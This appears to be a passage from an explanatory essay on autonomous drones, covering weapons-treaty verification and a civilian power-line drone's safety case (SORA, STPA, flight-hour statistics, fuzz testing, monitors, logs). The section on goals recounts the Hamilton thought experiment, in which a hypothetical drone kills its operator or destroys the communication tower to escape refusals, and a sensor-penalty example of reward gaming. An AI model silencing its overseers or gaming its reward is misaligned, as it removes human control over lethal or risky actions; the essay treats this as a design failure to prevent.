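The main disagreement is about what happens if circumstances change after launch. Pakistan objected that under some of the proposed wording, a commander could satisfy the rule by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even with no way to restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway pointed out that the law sometimes requires attackers to reassess, and wanted them to be able to act on the new judgment. For a drone with no radio link, this would mean keeping the search so short and the area so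 empty that nothing important is likely to change. Israel's position would give armies more freedom to launch weapons they can't restrain afterwards. Norway's position seems better for drones over a city, but makes little difference to a system that shoots down missiles over the sea.

### Whether anyone could check

Limits on autonomous drones would be harder to verify than a treaty on warships, which can rely on counting ships. Permitted and prohibited versions of a drone's software can run on the same aircraft and computer, and replacing one with the other may take only minutes. *Warfare* notes that even driverless cars use computer vision very similar to that in weapons.

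Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of each drone's software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and 100 of them carry a prohibited version. Checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten drones carried it, the chance would fall to 26%. If the army installed the prohibited version only the night before an attack, earlier inspections would find nothing, however many drones they covered.

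A fingerprint also doesn't show what the software does. Finding out requires testing the software or reading its code, and governments closely guard access to both. Turkey put on record in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Hardware is easier to inspect. An inspector can see whether a drone is able to receive commands. If it isn't, nobody can supervise it after launch, but a working receiver doesn't prove that anyone will.

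Logs would be much better evidence of what happened in a particular attack. A good log would record what the software recognised, its confidence score, and the limits people had set. The part stored on board usually burns with the drone, but the army could keep the launch settings on the ground. To stop officers from rewriting the settings after a disaster, it could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of them before each mission. Investigators could then check whether the file they received was the original. They still couldn't be sure that the drone had flown with those settings, and a government could refuse to hand over the file.

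Investigators can examine wreckage without the attacker's cooperation. Wreckage in Ukraine contained a readable target list, but only because somebody had left a computer unencrypted. The side that was attacked usually collects the wreckage, so outsiders may not trust its account. Wreckage also becomes available only after the harm is done. It would be most useful alongside logs, because investigators could compare a fingerprint recovered from a crashed drone with the one the army had lodged.

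Investigators can also learn from what a drone hit. If autonomous weapons could attack only tanks, radars and similar objects, a strike on a petrol station would look like a breach. But the attacker could reply that a person had picked the fuel tank, so the weapon did not meet the definition of autonomous. A treaty could close this loophole by treating the weapon as autonomous unless the state produces its launch records. Russia would be very unlikely to agree, and other governments might be reluctant to show their targeting files to an enemy.

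Because compliance is hard to check, sceptical governments have a good argument that an army obeying the rule could lose drones that a cheating enemy keeps. Still, a rule can do some good without inspectors. Military lawyers would apply it when their own army bought a weapon, and allies could refuse to supply parts to a state that openly broke it. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and armies have largely kept to it. But they gave up little by doing so, whereas a self-targeting drone may be one of the few that can reach the enemy under heavy jamming.

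## How an organisation can look for failures before it flies

The organisation planning a drone flight usually has the first chance to find out what could go wrong. Armed forces have official reviews for this. Civilian operators do much of the work themselves through hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm.

Suppose a company wants to inspect a power line that runs past a town. Its drone is 1.5 metres across and has a top speed of 20 metres per second. It leaves a box beside a substation, photographs the pylons and returns to the box, with nobody watching or controlling it. People set the route in advance, but software avoids obstacles and aircraft, decides when to turn back and chooses where to land in an emergency.

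### The European risk assessment

In the European Union, the company would probably use SORA, the "specific operations risk assessment". The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published the current version, 2.5, in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Norway accepted new applications under the older version only until 31 March 2026, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which EASA considers comparable to the risk from crewed aircraft.

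The company first works out the danger to people below using EASA's table, which combines the drone's size and top speed with population density. For this drone, the ground risk class is 4 over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre and 6 over a suburb with up to 5,000. The company must base the class on the most crowded place in the flight area, including a buffer around it where a failing drone could come down. Its drone never flies over the town, but the buffer includes the nearest row of houses, so the flight is in class 6.

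The company can lower that number by one if the drone is too light to break through a roof and most people nearby are indoors, and by one more if a parachute softens the impact.

The danger to other aircraft has four classes, from a (the lowest) to d. EASA suggests that airspace very close to obstacles may qualify for class a, because crewed aircraft rarely fly there. But helicopters also inspect power lines, so the company would be wiser to assume class b. The two results together give an assurance level from I to VI.

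| Precautions | Ground risk class | Assurance level | Who vouches for the drone's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | V | EASA, with a type certificate |
| Light drone, people mostly indoors | 5 | IV | EASA, with a design verification report |
| The same, plus a parachute | 4 | III | The designer, with a statement of compliance |

A parachute could therefore spare the company an EASA review of the whole design, but only if the company has evidence that the parachute works. SORA rates a precaution on both how well it works and how good the evidence is, then uses the lower rating.

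At level III, the company must also address 17 safety objectives on matters such as maintenance, training and bad weather. Only one, operating procedures, needs the strongest proof. Nine need a medium level of proof, six need a low level that the company or designer can mostly just declare, and one needs none. At level IV, none of the 17 has a low level of proof. Six objectives concern the crew's training, fitness, teamwork or mistakes. On an unsupervised flight, most of those mistakes would happen before take-off, when somebody enters the route.

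EASA's figures imply that a drone at level III may go out of control about once in 1,000 flight hours. Deaths stay below one per million hours only if no more than one in 1,000 of those failures kills somebody. That depends on the roofs, the parachute and the small number of people outdoors. A weekly market that fills the street beside the line would make the calculation wrong, even if the drone worked as well as the company expected.

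SORA also leaves out damage to critical infrastructure, which for this company includes the power line. A drone that short-circuits the line could black out the town without hitting anyone. EASA recommends a separate assessment with the line's owner. SORA doesn't cover security either, so the company must consider spoofing separately.

### Which commands would be unsafe

SORA is good for working out how much proof a flight needs, but it is less good for finding how this drone might hit these wires. The company could use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for that. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that accidents can happen when every part works as designed. The Mars Polar Lander's touchdown sensors gave a false signal when its legs unfolded. The software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Amazon's drones fell in Oregon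 after a very similar mistake.

In another example, a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as the test plan required. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software substituted a live missile that had a clear path. Checking each part for defects would have found nothing wrong.

An STPA team starts by listing the losses it wants to prevent, such as an injury or a blackout, and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. It then diagrams who or what controls the drone and asks how each command could be unsafe. The command to descend fast matters a lot here. EASA expects drones below 500 feet to avoid other aircraft mostly this way, but this drone flies beside high-voltage wires and could hit them on the way down.

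| How "descend fast" could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give the command | A helicopter approaches and the drone stays at its height |
| The software gives it in the wrong situation | The drone is directly above the wires |
| The timing or order is wrong | The drone descends before it has moved clear of the line |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The drone levels off in the helicopter's path, or hits the ground |

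Next the team asks why each of these might happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two kinds of cause. The controller may give an unsafe command, perhaps because the software mistakes a bird for a helicopter or because the wires have sagged in hot weather and no longer match the map. Or the drone may fail to carry out a correct command, perhaps because a gust pushes it sideways.

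The analysis ends with requirements. The company might decide that the drone must move 20 metres away from the line before descending. At 5 metres per second this takes four seconds, during which a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second covers 240 metres. The drone therefore has to detect helicopters at least 240 metres further away than it would need to over an open field. The company could easily miss this requirement if one team worked on avoiding aircraft and another on avoiding wires.

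Information can be unsafe too. *Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off* (2024) considers a drone that lands by looking for a printed marker. One danger it lists is that the camera system reports a landing position when the marker is out of sight. The company's drone could have the same problem if snow covered its box.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods did, plus many more, and cost much less. They helped develop STPA, so their claim is weaker evidence than an independent trial. The method doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. It also depends on including people who know the work, and a line engineer who knows how far the wires sag may be more useful than another software developer. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) links unsafe commands directly to losses,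 partly so that experts who don't know the method can follow the analysis.

Software that learns by trial and error is harder to analyse, because people can't read the rules it follows. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for a simulated drone that delivers parcels in a forest. The researchers divided the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Their method subjects each phase to disturbances such as winds of up to 40 miles an hour, delayed sensor readings and a camera with up to half its view blocked. The results help set limits on where and when the drone may fly, and suggest what to add to its training. Senczyszyn and colleagues say this can't guarantee safe behaviour.

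### When the goal itself is wrong

A drone can also do harm by achieving exactly the goal its makers set. Software trained by trial and error learns to maximise a score, and Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that this score implicitly defines all of the drone's objectives, including safety.

The best-known example is a simulated drone test that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in 2023, although the test never took place. In his scenario, the drone hunted anti-aircraft missile sites and a human gave the final permission to attack. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton said that training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked the operator who was refusing permission. He said that when the drone was then trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that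 the operator used.

The story spread widely as a report of a real simulation. On 2 June the society published a correction saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes Hamilton as saying, "We've never run that experiment." The story is therefore not evidence that any drone has behaved this way, but its logic is sound.

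Suppose the drone scores 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator refuses permission for three sites out of ten. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator and destroying all ten sites earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator lowers that score to 50, which makes obeying better. But the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the communications tower, so that refusals can't reach it, and then destroying all ten sites. The drone still gains by avoiding refusals because the designers have penalised only one way of doing so.

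They could instead award 10 points for every refused site, so that obeying also earns 100. The drone would then gain nothing from silencing the operator, but it might learn to propose targets that the operator is sure to refuse, because a refusal would earn points without an attack.

The power-line company could make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose it trains its software to take as many photographs as possible, with a penalty whenever the drone's distance sensor reads less than 5 metres. A thin wire is hard to detect from some angles, so the software could learn to approach from those angles and take close-up pictures without a penalty. The penalty should depend on the true distance, which a simulator can provide even when the drone's sensor misses the wire.

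An STPA team can ask how the drone could get a high score while causing one of the losses on the team's list. The team won't think of every way, but running the trained software many times in simulation and inspecting the highest-scoring flights, as well as the crashes, would probably catch some of those it missed.

### What clean flight hours can prove

After these analyses, the company will want to test the drone in flight. If the chance of failure in each hour is *p*, the chance of *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A drone with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of flying that long without a failure.

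| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | Time with ten drones flying four hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 75 days |
| More than 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 2 years |
| More than 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 20 years |

If one failure occurs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 474,000 hours to show a rate below one failure per 100,000 hours.

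EASA uses the same rule. An operator that wants to rely on test flights for some of its safety objectives needs at least 30 flight hours without a failure at level I, 300 at level II or 3,000 at level III. EASA doesn't consider the method feasible from level IV upwards.

A drone that fails on average once in 3,000 hours is three times better than level III seems to require, yet it has only a 37% chance of passing the test by flying 3,000 hours without a failure. The company should therefore expect either to need a much better drone or to start again at least once. It will be tempted to discount a failure that comes late in the test, such as in hour 2,900.

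Hours flown without a failure are also evidence only about the software and conditions the company tested. If it flew 3,000 such hours but only 30 of them in rain, the upper limit on the failure rate in rain is one in 10 hours. An average over all 3,000 hours would hide this. EASA asks for tests across the full range of intended conditions, including the extremes.

Strictly speaking, the count of flight hours restarts from zero after a software update. Restarting would be excessive for a change to how the drone compresses photographs, as long as that code can't interfere with the flight controls. But if the update changes how the drone measures height, the earlier hours provide very little evidence that the new version is safe. EASA lets earlier hours count if the drone's designer confirms that the differences don't undermine the results, so the reliability of those hours as evidence depends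 heavily on whether the designer understands how the parts affect one another.

A new location causes a similar problem. In EASA's example, an operator flies 3,000 hours over places with up to 500 people per square kilometre without losing control, and may then be allowed to fly over places with up to 5,000. The operator has to show that the busier places bring no new hazards, or that it has dealt with them. Meeting this condition properly is hard, because a town has more cranes, cables and radio signals than farmland, as well as more people.

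### Simulation and fuzz testing

Waiting for rare problems to turn up by chance is slow, so testers also try to cause them. In fuzz testing, they feed a system many unexpected inputs to see what breaks. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the mistakes people make with drones.

Chambers and colleagues had good reason to look for failures before flying, because in spring 2023 one of their own autonomous drones crossed its geofence and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. A corner of the planned route touched the geofence, and nobody had specified what the drone should do if it crossed. The supervising pilot had also left the throttle too high, lost track of where the drone was going and reacted late. The researchers call it "very shortsighted" to blame the operator, since a system should be designed with such mistakes in mind.

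Chambers and colleagues test drones in three stages. First, a program imitates human mistakes in a simulator, in many combinations, such as moving the throttle during take-off in a strong wind and then changing the flight mode. Real people then repeat selected tests in the simulator to show whether they notice what is going wrong. Finally, after a safety review, people repeat some of these tests outdoors with real drones, where they face glare from the sun and the risk of a real crash. They report that each stage revealed different problems.

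Simulation is necessary because there are too many combinations to test in real flights. Ten possible mistakes in six flight modes and five stages of flight make 300 tests, and pairing those tests makes 90,000. At ten minutes each, flying all the pairs would take 15,000 hours.

Nobody supervises the power-line drone in flight, so the company should concentrate its tests on what people do beforehand. It could swap two coordinates, give the drone yesterday's map, leave out the geofence action or let a technician open the box during landing. It should also send the software delayed and contradictory sensor readings.

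A fuzz test that finds no faults doesn't establish a failure rate, because the 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests resemble ordinary flights, and fuzz tests are deliberately unusual. They are good for finding faults, and the company learns most from the tests that the drone fails.

Simulators can also be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for catching space debris, which its developers checked against 20 requirements. In simulation, the arm seemed to meet some requirements that the physical hardware could not. The report also describes a project on drones that inspect mines, where there is no satellite signal. That team combined a simulator with laboratory experiments to check whether a drone that lost its signal could retrace its path and land. The power-line company should likewise repeat some simulated failures with a real drone,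 starting far from any wires.

### A simple monitor for complex software

No amount of testing will find every fault, so the company also needs protection during the flight. One option is a small, separate computer that monitors a few things, such as position, height and battery level. If the drone breaks a limit, this computer cuts the motors and opens the parachute, whatever the main software is doing. Its program has only a few rules, so it is much easier to check than one that recognises wires in a photograph.

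A monitor can also greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose 3,000 flight hours without a breach show that the main software lets the drone leave its permitted area less than once in 1,000 hours. The company then makes the drone leave the area on purpose 300 times, and the monitor stops it every time, so the monitor probably misses fewer than one breach in 100. If the software and the monitor fail for unrelated reasons, the drone will escape less than once in 100,000 hours. Each estimate has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined figure is at least 90%. Testing the main software alone to that standard would take 300,000 hours.

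The weak point is the assumption that the failures would happen "for unrelated reasons", which neither test checks. To avoid a common-cause failure, the monitor needs its own receiver and power supply, and preferably a different way of measuring position. This adds weight and expense and shortens each flight. SORA probably wouldn't require an independent monitor for this flight, so the company would have to decide whether one was worth the money.

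In the space-debris project, monitors detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced. But Senczyszyn and colleagues warn that safety systems of this kind work well against known hazards and struggle with behaviour that the designers didn't anticipate. A monitor that checks only position and height won't react if the drone flies into a wire inside the permitted area.

A monitor can also react too often. EASA counts any unplanned emergency termination as a loss of control, even if the drone comes down inside its flight area. A monitor that opened the parachute by mistake once in 1,000 hours would use up the whole level III allowance.

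### Limits on where the drone flies and how fast the fleet grows

Like a light show, the inspection flight needs a geofence and an empty buffer. EASA's basic rule is that the buffer should be at least as wide as the flight area is high, so a drone that flies up to 60 metres needs a buffer of 60 metres. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that fails at that height and at its top speed of 20 metres per second could travel 70 metres horizontally during its 3.5-second fall. The company should therefore either widen the buffer or make the drone fly more slowly near the town.

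The parachute makes the buffer problem worse. A drone that descends at 5 metres per second takes 12 seconds to come down from 60 metres, and a wind of 10 metres per second would carry it 120 metres in that time. It would land more gently but further away, possibly in somebody's garden. EASA tells operators to consider this drift. The main drawback of a wide buffer is that the company may have to inspect the pylons nearest the houses with a crew present. The limit fails if the drone's position reading is wrong or, as Chambers and colleagues found, if nobody has programmed what the drone should do at the boundary.

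Staged release means starting with a few drones in the emptiest places and expanding as the evidence improves. The company could fly its first 3,000 hours over farmland. This would delay the savings it hoped for, and the early flights couldn't reveal problems that exist only near the town.

Updates also need stages, because a new fault may affect every updated drone in the same conditions, such as the first frost. If the company has updated only one drone by then, it loses one instead of ten. Stages don't reduce losses from a fault that strikes at random once in 100 flight hours. The company will lose about one drone before discovering it, whether it updates one drone or all ten, and updating one first only makes the discovery take longer.

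### Logs, reports and the power to stop flights

When something goes wrong, the company has to be able to find out why. Chambers and colleagues discovered the misplaced throttle by replaying the flight from its records. The power-line drone's log should include its sensor readings and software version as well as its decisions.

The log should also be hard to alter. Each entry can contain a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one, and the drone can send copies of the fingerprints to an outside organisation during the flight. Storage is cheap, but managers have a reason to keep less, because a complete log may help somebody sue the company. Protecting the log from changes also doesn't correct errors in the original data, such as a false satellite position, and the last few seconds may be missing if the drone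 burns before it can transmit them.

Incident reporting lets a company learn from failures that hurt nobody, which are far more common than fatal ones. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and people who report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty. For the power-line company, the main drawbacks are the staff time that reporting takes and the flights postponed during investigations.

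The 3,000-hour rule gives a company with 2,900 clean hours a strong reason to call a crash a "precautionary landing". The person who classifies incidents should therefore not be the one who wants to expand the fleet, and the regulator should be able to compare the reports with the logs.

The company should also give a named person the authority to stop flights, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Neither should depend on the inspection department for a bonus. Some inspections will be lost as a result, including a few that would have gone well.

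An unsupervised drone may fail at three in the morning, and the named person can't stop further flights if they don't know about the failure. After any lost contact or emergency landing, the system could automatically hold all the drones on the ground until the named person releases them. This rule would have kept Amazon's second drone in Arizona on the ground. It would also make pressure from managers a little easier to resist, because the drones would stay grounded unless the person signed for their release. But the company would create another moral crumple zone if it ignored the person's advice and kept them only to have somebody to blame.

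### A plan for paying victims

SORA doesn't cover liability or insurance, so a company could complete the assessment without deciding who pays for a broken roof. It should decide this before the first flight. The simplest plan is to pay for ordinary damage quickly, without asking the victim to prove anyone was careless, and to insure against the rest. Amazon paid for the cable its drone cut in Waco, which suggests companies can pay this way when the sums are small.

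Suppose the drone goes out of control once every 1,000 flight hours, and one such failure in ten damages property, at an average cost of €5,000. The damage then costs an average of 50 cents per flight hour, which the company can easily afford. Paying for it directly also gives the company a reason to prevent crashes. A death or a long blackout is too rare and expensive to handle this way, so the company needs insurance for those.

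The plan could still leave people uncompensated. An insurer may refuse to pay if the company installed an update that the policy didn't cover, or if somebody spoofed the drone. A blackout would also affect thousands of households, each losing perhaps €50 of food, and few would hire a lawyer to recover it. The company could agree in advance with the power line's owner on a fixed payment per household, since the owner would know which homes lost power and for how long.
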